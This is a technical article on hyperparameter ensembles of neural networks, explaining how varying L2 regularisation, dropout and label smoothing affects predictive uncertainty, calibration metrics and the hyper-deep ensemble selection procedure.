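# Hyperparameter ensembles: varying L2 regularisation, dropout and label smoothing to improve predictive uncertainty

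## Ensembles, hyperparameters and how predictive uncertainty is measured

A hyperparameter ensemble averages the outputs of neural networks trained for the same task on the same data but with different training settings. Researchers build one mainly to get better probabilities. A network that sorts medical scans, for example, should be accurate, but it should also assign low probabilities to answers that are likely to be wrong, so that a doctor can take over those cases. The rival method, the deep ensemble, is simpler because its members share the same settings and differ only by chance.

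### Networks, settings and averages

A classifier takes an input x, say a photograph, and produces one real number (a logit) for each of K possible classes. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right four times out of five, and often they are not. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

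A hyperparameter is a setting that ordinary weight training leaves alone. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, write the weights as θ and the hyperparameters as λ. Training then looks for

θ̂(λ) = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(θ; x, y, λ) + Ω(θ, λ) over the training data,

where ℓ measures the errors and Ω is a penalty. Gradient steps change θ, while λ stays where the experimenter put it, usually after trying several values and keeping the one that scored best on held-out validation data. The hyperparameters that matter here are the strength of L2 regularisation (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), the rate of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the amount of label smoothing (moving a fraction of the target probability from the true class to all classes equally). Move λ and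 the minimum moves too, so two networks with identical starting weights can still end up predicting differently.

The standard recipe for a deep ensemble comes from a decade-old paper. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, drew random starting weights for M networks, trained each on the whole dataset with its own shuffling of the examples, and averaged the predicted probabilities:

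p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

They recommended ensembles of five networks (M = 5). They also tried the older method of training each member on a random resample of the data, which made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

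In a deep ensemble, the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied them separately and found that both make members differ, the starting weights more so. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but note that M networks require M times as much computation and that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

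### Scoring a probability

Accuracy ignores the probabilities altogether, so the experiments need other scores. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability given to the true class yₙ of each of N test examples:

NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ)

Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the true class costs 0.105, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so a handful of confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is gentler. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with tₙₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

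Brier = (1/N) Σₙ (1/K) Σₖ (p(k | xₙ) − tₙₖ)²

Some papers leave out the factor 1/K, which makes their Brier scores K times larger.

NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that NLL can over-emphasise very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. In practice the two mostly agree, and Wenzel and colleagues found them strongly correlated.

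Calibration is a narrower property, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model is from it. The method sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, then compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) · |accⱼ − confⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of predictions in bin j. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width.

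ECE is intuitive and widely used, but it is not a proper scoring rule, and a useless model can get a perfect ECE. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every image has confidence 0.1 and is right one time in ten, so its ECE is zero. A network that is right 95% of the time, always has confidence 0.98 and spreads the other 0.02 evenly over the remaining classes has a worse ECE of 0.03. NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, and both rank the network above the useless model. The network's NLL is 0.32 against 2.30 for the useless model, and its Brier score is 0.010 against 0.090.

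ECE is also noisy. In a bin of 100 predictions with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about four percentage points. Because the formula takes absolute values, these errors add up across bins instead of cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set. The result also depends on the choice of bins. An ECE gap of 0.002 between two ensembles is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless it recurs across training runs and datasets.

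In real experiments, too, ECE can get worse while error rate and NLL improve. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles of eight networks on Covertype, a large table of forest data with seven classes. Choosing the weight decay to suit the ensemble rather than a single network lowered the error rate from 3.31% to 3.16% and NLL from 0.084 to 0.083, but raised ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.

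Much miscalibration has a cheap cure. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

p(k | x; T) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The experimenter picks the T with the lowest NLL on validation data. For a single network, the order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a 110-layer network for CIFAR-100.

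If an ensemble's only advantage is a lower ECE, temperature scaling might have achieved the same by fitting one number, with little extra computation. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore treats temperature scaling as a way to remove a confounder when comparing models. But temperature scaling does not better identify which predictions to doubt. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studies classifiers that may decline to answer, and found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but did not bring the classifiers closer to declining the right cases. Deep ensembles did, because they ranked correct predictions above wrong ones more reliably.

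### Why averaging helps, and when diversity does not

The case for averaging rests on a short piece of mathematics. The function −log is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never above the average of its values:

−log[(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)] ≤ (1/M) Σₘ [−log pₘ(y | x)]

The left side is the ensemble's NLL on one example and the right side is the mean NLL of its members. Since this holds for every example, it holds for the whole test set. Suppose two members give the true class 0.9 and 0.3. Their NLLs are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, and its NLL is 0.511. The difference, 0.144, is diversity's contribution, and it gives a useful way to split the loss:

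ensemble NLL = members' mean NLL − diversity's contribution

The contribution is zero only when all members give the true class the same probability. It does not depend on how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

The guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member, not with its best one. In the example, the member that predicted 0.9 would have done far better alone, but nobody knows beforehand which member that will be. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, prove the inequality along with a lower bound: the ensemble's NLL cannot be lower than that of an oracle that picks the best member for each input. The same argument covers the Brier score, which is also convex. It does not cover ECE, and averaging individually well-calibrated networks can produce an under-confident ensemble.

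In practice the gain is large. In the ImageNet experiment of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, NLL fell from 0.959 for one network to 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten. Because all members had the same settings and so performed about equally well, almost all of the drop came from diversity. A hyperparameter ensemble can beat a single well-tuned network even when its members are worse on average. In one CIFAR-100 ensemble of Wenzel and colleagues, whose four members share most of their weights, the members averaged an NLL of 0.904 and the ensemble scored 0.678, compared with 0.811 for the single network.

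More diversity does not always improve an ensemble. If the weaker of the two members gave the true class 0.2 instead of 0.3, diversity's contribution would grow from 0.144 to 0.260, but the members' mean NLL would rise from 0.655 to 0.857, and the ensemble's NLL would worsen from 0.511 to 0.598. Gillis and Trappenberg make the same point about the general theory, noting that diversity helps if all else stays fixed, but that changes that raise diversity rarely leave all else fixed. This trade-off is central to hyperparameter ensembles because varying the settings usually means giving some members a worse one, whereas a deep ensemble can give every member the best setting found. Varying the settings helps only if diversity's contribution grows by more than the members' mean NLL.

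Varying the members of an ensemble sometimes works better than repeating the best one. Zaidi and colleagues varied the architecture of the members, not their regularisation. Their ensembles outperformed a deep ensemble built from the best of 15,625 candidate architectures, although the members of the varied ensembles were weaker on average.

Diversity's contribution to the loss depends on the true labels and on the members' strength, so papers usually report a separate measure of diversity. The most common is normalised disagreement, which is the share of test examples on which two members predict different classes, averaged over all pairs and divided by the error rate. Poor networks disagree more because their mistakes are partly random, and Fort and colleagues introduced the division to correct for this. Under their formula, two networks with unrelated errors and the same accuracy a have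 a normalised disagreement of 2a + (1 − a)(K − 2)/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. This is about 1.89 for ten classes and 90% accuracy. Real deep ensembles score lower; Wenzel and colleagues measured 1.39 for four 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. The measure doesn't capture differences in confidence, so two members that choose the same class with confidences of 0.95 and 0.55 count as agreeing completely.

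An alternative uses the full probabilities. Entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k), is high when a prediction is spread over many classes. The entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members,

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

is zero when all members give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. It needs no labels, so it also works on new data after deployment. It is not the same number as diversity's contribution to NLL, though. If the example with 0.9 and 0.3 has only two classes, the entropy difference is 0.205 whichever class is true, while the contribution to NLL is 0.144 if the first class is true and 0.413 if the second is.

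### Shifted data

All of this assumes that the test data resemble the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, caused for example by a new camera, bad weather or a change of hospital. Accuracy usually falls under shift, and a good model's confidence should fall with it. Good calibration on ordinary test data only weakly predicts whether this happens, so researchers test it directly on shifted data.

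The usual test for image classifiers comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It corrupts images in 15 ways, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, and keeps the labels the same. The CIFAR-10 version is called CIFAR-10-C, and the rules discourage training on the corruptions. The benchmark is still in regular use, but papers use it differently, so their results are hard to compare directly. There are four extra corruption types, so *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts 19 for CIFAR, while Ovadia and colleagues used 16. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports only the highest severity, while others average over all five.

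Such results may also not hold for larger images. Wenzel and colleagues ran their corruption test on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the benchmark paper, warned that robustness on images of that size does not predict robustness on larger ones.

The experiments on hyperparameter ensembles address three questions. The first is whether varying hyperparameters works better than varying initialisations with the same number of members, or at least helps when the two are combined. The second is which hyperparameters are worth varying, since each affects confidence differently. The third is whether any advantage on clean test data persists when the data shift.

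## What L2 regularisation, dropout and label smoothing change in a network's predictions

L2 regularisation, dropout and label smoothing all stop a network from fitting its training labels as closely as it could, and usually make it less confident. But they affect its predictions on different inputs. This matters for an ensemble because varying a setting helps only if the members then disagree where the answer is in doubt. Wenzel and colleagues varied a dropout rate and several L2 strengths in their small networks. In their larger networks, they varied the strength of label smoothing and six L2 strengths, one for each block of layers.

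The mechanisms are easiest to see in linear models, where a few lines of algebra give exact answers. The worked examples below illustrate these mechanisms but do not report measurements on real networks.

### L2 regularisation

An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. For linear regression with squared error, statisticians call the result ridge regression. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, splits its solution into separate directions, each a weighted combination of the inputs. Let s² be the sum of the squared training inputs along one direction, so that s² is large where the data vary a lot and zero where they do not vary at all. If b̂ is the coefficient that ordinary least squares would choose there, ridge regression picks the b that minimises

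s²(b − b̂)² + λb², which is b = b̂ · s² / (s² + λ).

Suppose three members use λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, and b̂ is 1 in every direction. The middle columns of this table give the members' coefficients. The last column gives the coefficient's Bayesian posterior standard deviation if the label noise and the prior both have variance 1.

| s² | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Largest minus smallest | Remaining uncertainty |
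|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The members agree closely at s² = 100, the best-measured direction, as they should, but are far apart at s² = 1, where the data are moderately informative. At s² = 0.01 they agree again, with the same gap of 0.09 as at s² = 100, although the data have hardly narrowed down the coefficient. For any two values of λ, the gap is widest where s² equals the square root of their product, so the range of λ determines where the members disagree.

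Real labels are noisy, which complicates the bottom row. With noise of variance 1, the least-squares estimate at s² = 0.01 would typically be off by about 10, and a tenth of that error would carry over to the member with λ = 0.1. But this effect also fades as s² goes to zero. For example, if a blood pressure model is trained only on patients who never took a certain drug, every member gives the drug a coefficient of exactly zero, whatever its λ, and the members agree about a patient who takes it. Varying λ alone can therefore produce no disagreement even where the model has no relevant data.

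Random initialisation does not help in this linear case, because the ridge loss has a single minimum and every starting point leads to the same weights. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, treat this as a failed sanity check for the usual deep ensemble. They also describe a method that adds fresh random noise to each member's training labels and penalises the distance of its weights from a random point drawn from the prior instead of from zero. They prove that if the noise and the prior are known, the members are then exact draws from the Bayesian posterior. In the blood-pressure example, each member would keep its own random coefficient for the drug, so the members would disagree about the drug's effect. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already used a neural-network version of the idea, which significantly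 outperformed ensembles without any prior mechanism.

Neural networks have many minima, so their starting weights matter. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of 100 networks, averaging the results over training sets of 10 to 50,000 images. Random initialisation alone improved on a single network. Adding random prior functions made little difference to predictions for one image at a time, but it helped a lot with joint predictions, which assign a probability to the labels of several images together. NLL, the Brier score and ECE all assess predictions for one image at a time, so an ensemble can do well on all three and still be poor at representing uncertainty shared across images, for example across a group of related ones.

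The linear picture also fails because of normalisation layers, which most modern image networks contain. Such a layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before it by a constant has almost no effect on its output, as *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) points out. Weight decay still affects training through the effective learning rate. A given gradient step changes the direction of large weights less, so keeping the weights small keeps the effective step large. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured this in a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell to a tenth over the first 50 passes through the data. This difference in learning rate between training with and without weight decay accounted for nearly all of the benefit of weight decay.

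In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained 18-layer networks with the same λ but different initial learning rates, and lowered the rate at the end of every run. They observed that the networks finished with the same training loss and total weight size, and so the same penalised objective, but different test errors. The size of the final weights therefore cannot explain why weight decay helps. Their explanation is that a network which already classifies its training data perfectly can always lower its loss by growing its weights. Weight decay prevents that growth, so the loss stays above zero and the training steps stay noisy. They conjecture, with support from experiments, that this noise moves the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to the weights. The test error was lowest at an intermediate value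 of the learning rate times λ.

In a deep network, then, training with a larger λ follows a different path and reaches a different solution, rather than a shrunken copy of the same one. Two members with different λ may therefore disagree on inputs where the ridge formula predicts agreement. This helps hyperparameter ensembles, because the blind spot in the table may not carry over in full. It also means that a range of λ that works at one learning rate may not work at another.

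The effect of weight decay on a single member's confidence is better documented. Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that too little harmed calibration, which kept improving well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) found that the log-likelihood improved with stronger decay up to a rate of about 0.001, ten times a common default for residual networks.

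Much of this may come from the last layer. The logits are linear in its weights, so halving them has the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 2. In graph neural networks, which classify items such as papers linked by citations, *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) traced the influence of weight decay on confidence essentially to this layer. Changing the decay only there corrected the confidence far better than changing it in every layer, which also reduced accuracy. Two ensemble members that differed only in the scale of the last layer would predict the same classes with different confidence. Temperature scaling can produce that difference with almost no extra computation, whereas different decay in the earlier layers can change what the network learns to detect.

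### Dropout

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presents dropout as a substitute for averaging many large networks that needs less computation. Each training step switches off random units, so it trains a different thinned network, and all the thinned networks share their weights. At test time dropout is off, and the complete network, with suitably scaled weights, approximates the average of the thinned networks' predictions.

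For linear regression, dropout applied to the inputs has an exact translation into L2 regularisation. With drop rate p, each input is multiplied by 0 with probability p and by 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This multiplier has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). Averaged over the random multipliers, the squared error becomes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + (p/(1 − p)) Σⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²) βⱼ²

where i runs over the training examples and j over the inputs. The second term is an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each input. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at a drop rate of 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8. If all inputs have been scaled to the same size, Hastie notes, the solution is identical to ridge regression. In that case varying the drop rate and varying λ are the same experiment.

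Without that scaling, dropout and L2 regularisation differ. If the inputs are uncorrelated but have different sizes, dropout multiplies every least-squares coefficient by 1 − p. Members with drop rates of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore keep 90% and 50% of each coefficient, however well the data determine it, whereas an L2 penalty would barely change the well-determined coefficients. Dropout also puts no penalty on an input that is zero in every training example, like the drug in the blood-pressure model. Under gradient descent, that input's weight stays at its random starting value, so members with different initialisations give the drug different weights until an L2 penalty pulls them all to zero.

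The gap widens for classifiers. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the approximate penalty for logistic regression, a linear model that predicts a probability qᵢ for each example:

½ · (p/(1 − p)) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) xᵢⱼ² βⱼ²

The factor qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is 0.25 when qᵢ = 0.5 and 0.01 when qᵢ = 0.99. Dropout therefore penalises a large weight only lightly if the input is usually absent and leads to a confident prediction whenever it is present, as with a rare but decisive word in a document. In a simulation with 75 training examples, 50 inputs were useful, each active 4% of the time, and another 1,000 were useless and always active. On test examples with an active useful input, dropout was right 73% of the time and L2 regularisation 66%, each with its best setting. Over all test examples the difference was small, 55% against 53%. *On the Inductive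 Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold, 2014) constructs some data distributions that provably suit dropout better and others that suit L2 better.

So an ensemble that varies both settings gets some variety that neither would supply alone, at least in linear classifiers. The effect of dropout is less predictable in deep networks. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) defines the dropout penalty as the difference between the training loss with dropout and the loss without it. In networks with several layers, this penalty can be negative, depends on the labels, and often does not rise steadily with the drop rate. A member with a drop rate of 0.4 is therefore not necessarily more regularised than one with a rate of 0.2, and evenly spaced rates may not produce even steps in regularisation.

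Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time, passes the same input through one trained network many times, and averages the results. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) interprets the spread of these passes as uncertainty about the weights. All the passes share one set of trained weights and normally one drop rate. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes choosing that rate by NLL on validation data. A hyperparameter ensemble that varies dropout trains a separate network for each rate and, in the standard form of dropout, switches dropout off for prediction. Each member then always gives the same prediction for the same input, and members disagree because of differences in what they learned.

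The linear model shows why the two kinds of spread are not interchangeable. For a new input x, the variance of Monte Carlo dropout is (p/(1 − p)) Σⱼ xⱼ²βⱼ², where p is the drop rate and the βⱼ are the coefficients. More training data do not reduce this variance unless the drop rate is retuned. For example, with one input of 1, a coefficient of 1 and a drop rate of 0.5, the variance is 1 whether the model has seen a hundred training examples or a million.

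Wenzel and colleagues report results for Monte Carlo dropout on the wide 28-layer network that they also used for their ensembles. On CIFAR-100, it had a slightly worse NLL than a single tuned network (0.830 against 0.811) and lower accuracy (77.6% against 80.1%), but a better ECE (0.050 against 0.062). A deep ensemble of four such networks had a better NLL than either, at 0.661.

### Label smoothing

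Label smoothing changes the training targets rather than constraining the weights. With K classes and strength α, the target for the true class falls from 1 to 1 − α + α/K, and every other class gets α/K. With ordinary labels, a network can always reduce its training loss by widening the gap between the true class's logit and the others. With smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, which for ten classes is log 91 ≈ 4.5 when α = 0.1 and log 41 ≈ 3.7 when α = 0.2.

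Now take three members with strengths 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and suppose that each fits its targets exactly.

| | True class | Each of the nine other classes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.867 |
| Average of the three predictions | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.500 |

The average equals the prediction of the single network with α = 0.1, so the other two members add nothing. Yet the entropy measure of disagreement, the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, is 0.500 − 0.456, or about 0.045 nats. Smoothing alone causes this difference, since subtracting α/K from each smoothed prediction and dividing by 1 − α turns them all back into 1 and 0. Normalised disagreement is zero because all members choose the same class, and diversity contributes only 0.003 nats to NLL. If an ensemble with mixed smoothing shows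 high entropy-based diversity, part of it may be an artefact of the targets.

Ensemble members do not fit their targets exactly on new images, and label smoothing also changes what they learn. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined the activations just before the output layer. Without smoothing, each class's training examples formed a broad cluster, and an image could lie closer to some wrong classes than to others. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and roughly equally far from all the wrong classes, so most of the information about which classes an image resembled was lost.

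The loss appeared when small "student" networks were trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing gave a better teacher, at 0.59%, but a worse student, at 0.91%. An ensemble may have a similar problem. When a member is wrong, the ensemble's NLL depends on how much probability that member gave the true class, and a member that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other classes doesn't indicate which of them is plausible.

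Label smoothing improves the calibration of single networks. The table gives the ECE that Müller and colleagues measured, with temperature scaling of the unsmoothed network for comparison.

| Task | Neither | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 56-layer network | 0.150 | 0.024 (α = 0.05) | 0.021 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 network | 0.071 | 0.035 (α = 0.1) | 0.022 |
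| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 (α = 0.1) | 0.018 |

Temperature scaling did at least as well in every row, without retraining. In translation, smoothing improved ECE but worsened NLL, and no choice of temperature closed the NLL gap. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning can significantly degrade language models' calibration and that smoothing counteracts this.

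A doctor who wants to review only the doubtful scans needs wrong predictions to get lower confidence than right ones, and label smoothing makes confidence less reliable for this purpose. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers and street-scene models from scratch, changing only the smoothing strength α, and let each model reject its least confident predictions. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate over all inputs, but as the models rejected more, the smoothed ones made more errors on the predictions they kept than the unsmoothed ones did, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. To keep errors to at most 1% of accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly everything.

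Their explanation starts from the gradients. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing of strength α pushes the top logit down by an extra α(c − 1/K), where c is the true probability that the predicted class is right and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the push is 0.089 for a prediction with c = 0.99 and 0.040 for one with c = 0.5. If the network was equally confident in both, smoothing lowers its confidence more in the prediction that is more likely to be right. Average confidence may then come closer to average accuracy while the ranking of predictions by confidence gets worse. Smoothing did more harm on unfamiliar images. When Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and kept the most confident tenth (9,088 images), an unsmoothed network made 168 errors and one with α = 0.1 made 470.

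Dividing the logits by their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence score recovered most of the ranking quality that smoothed networks had lost, and made almost no difference to unsmoothed ones. This score is not a probability, so it does not fit directly into an ensemble that averages probabilities. The experiments also covered only single networks. Averaging usually improves the ranking and might offset some of the damage in a mixed ensemble, but these results give no reason to expect that varying α would work better than leaving smoothing out.

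### The Bayesian reading

Each of the three settings has a Bayesian interpretation, and the one for L2 regularisation is exact in the linear case. If the label noise has variance σ² and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², the most probable weights are the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². With σ² = 1, λ values of 0.1, 1 and 10 correspond to prior standard deviations of 3.2, 1 and 0.32, so large weights are more plausible under a small λ. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* shows that, under an independence assumption, label smoothing also acts like a prior, but on the predicted probabilities instead of the weights.

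Someone unsure how wide the prior should be can put a prior on the width as well, which makes the model hierarchical. Its prediction averages over both levels:

p(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | λ, D) p(λ | D) dθ dλ

where D is the training data. A deep ensemble keeps λ fixed and roughly covers the inner average over the weights θ. A hyperparameter ensemble with varied initialisations tries to cover both. When Wenzel and colleagues submitted their paper to the NeurIPS conference, one reviewer described such ensembles as roughly consisting of samples from the posterior of a hierarchical model, and found it "a bit disappointing" that the authors had not discussed the connection. The paper does make a narrower link. For the hyper-batch ensemble, whose members share most of their weights, it interprets the step that tunes the hyperparameters as fitting an approximate posterior, with a uniform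 prior over the hyperparameters.

The reviewer's description is useful if "roughly" is taken seriously. Each ensemble member is the single best fit from a training run, not a random draw from the plausible fits. In the linear model, total posterior variance is the average variance within each λ plus the variance between the λs' mean predictions, and an ensemble of ridge solutions captures only the second part. For the untested drug with σ² = 1, the variances within the three strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, which average 3.7 if the strengths are equally likely. The variance between them is zero, so the ensemble misses all of the uncertainty. In real networks, varying the initialisation restores some of it, but not necessarily the right amount.

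Normalisation layers further weaken the interpretation of L2 regularisation as a Gaussian prior. The scale of the weights before such a layer barely affects its output, so wide and narrow priors over those weights represent practically the same beliefs about what the network computes. Changing λ still changes the trained network, as D'Angelo and colleagues found, but by altering the course of training, which the prior does not describe.

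Then there is the choice of members. Bayes' rule weights each setting by how well it explains the data on its own. Greedy ensemble selection adds, one at a time, the trained model that most improves the ensemble's validation score, so a model's value depends on which others are already in. Consider three models that give these probabilities to the true classes of two validation examples:

| Model | Example 1 | Example 2 | Mean NLL alone | Mean NLL averaged with A |
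|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.511 | 0.394 |

Greedy selection takes A first and then C, the worst model on its own, because C is strong where A is weak. If the same pattern repeated over a hundred such pairs of examples, and all three models began with equal prior weight, Bayes' rule would give B about a tenth of A's weight and C less than a billionth. The same reviewer asked why the procedure may pick one model repeatedly, since it could end up with K copies of a single network. Wenzel and colleagues allow repeats because they act as weights in the average. These weights measure how useful a model is to the ensemble, not the probability that its setting is the right one, and the spread of a greedily chosen ensemble does not estimate posterior uncertainty.

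## Hyper-deep ensembles: the search procedure and its results

The hyper-deep ensemble runs greedy selection twice, first on the networks trained in a hyperparameter search and then on retrained versions of the networks selected in the first round. Wenzel and colleagues designed it to give the best possible predictions when computation is not limited, and hoped later researchers would use it as a simple, strong baseline.

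### A grid of networks

All the networks one could train for a task can be arranged in a grid, where each row has its own starting weights and each column has its own hyperparameters. A deep ensemble is a column. Wenzel and colleagues call a row a "fixed init hyper ensemble", or fixed-initialisation ensemble. A hyper-deep ensemble can take its members from anywhere in a block of several rows and columns, so they may all come from a single row or column.

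Ordinary tuning often produces a row of networks trained with different settings. Someone who tries 50 settings normally keeps the best network and throws the other 49 away. In *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (2004), Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues showed how to use the models that tuning would discard. They generated libraries of thousands of models with different learning algorithms and settings, then built ensembles from them by greedy selection. Auto-sklearn, a program that automates the choice of a model, later adopted the method. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had examined the method's effect on predictive uncertainty.

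The selection method works with any starting weights. These were kept fixed along a row only to isolate the effect of the hyperparameters.

### The algorithm, step by step

The procedure needs two numbers: κ, the number of search trials, and K, the target size of the ensemble.

1. Draw κ hyperparameter settings at random from chosen ranges and train one network with each.
2. Use greedy selection to pick up to K different networks from these κ, judging each candidate by the ensemble's score on validation data, such as NLL.
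3. Take the settings of the selected networks and train each one from K random initialisations. This gives up to K² networks.
4. Run greedy selection again on the K² networks. The result is the hyper-deep ensemble.

Greedy selection can pick the same network more than once. In the earlier example, network A assigned probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 to the true classes of two validation examples, B assigned 0.88 and 0.50, and C assigned 0.40 and 0.90. After A and C have been selected, the procedure continues as follows.

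| Networks selected so far | Averaged probabilities | Validation NLL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.3993 |
| A, C | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.3937 |
| A, C, A | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.3835 |
| A, C, A, A | 0.78, 0.60 | 0.3829 |

Adding any network as a fifth pick would raise the NLL, so the selection stops. Network A has three quarters of the weight and C has one quarter. The ensemble would contain only two different networks even if K were 3.

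The same stopping rule prevents the procedure from returning K copies of one network, a concern raised by one reviewer. Adding a second copy of the only member leaves the average unchanged, so it cannot improve the score. If no other network helps, the procedure returns a single network. However, the published pseudo-code keeps looping while the number of different networks is at most K, so an implementation that follows it literally could include one too many. *NOMU* (2021), which uses hyper-deep ensembles as a baseline, describes the result as having at most the target number of unique networks.

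Step 2 always picks the network with the best individual score first. If the same score is used to rank single networks, a deep ensemble built after the search would use that network's setting too. Step 3 therefore trains a complete deep ensemble with the best single setting, and step 4 may choose it. The hyper-deep ensemble can still do worse than that deep ensemble, because greedy selection does not try every combination and a lead on the validation data can disappear on the test data.

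The comparison is also uneven because, with K = 5, step 4 chooses from 25 networks, whereas the deep ensemble uses the only five it trained. Some of the advantage could come from having more candidates, whatever their hyperparameters. Training 25 networks with the best setting and greedily selecting five would test this, but the paper does not include that experiment.

### What it costs

Wenzel and colleagues count the networks that must be trained when κ = 50 and K = 5. The search trains 50. Training the five selected settings from five initialisations each gives 25 networks, but five of these already exist from the search, so only 20 are new and the total is 70. Without the first selection, training all 50 settings from five initialisations each would require 250 networks.

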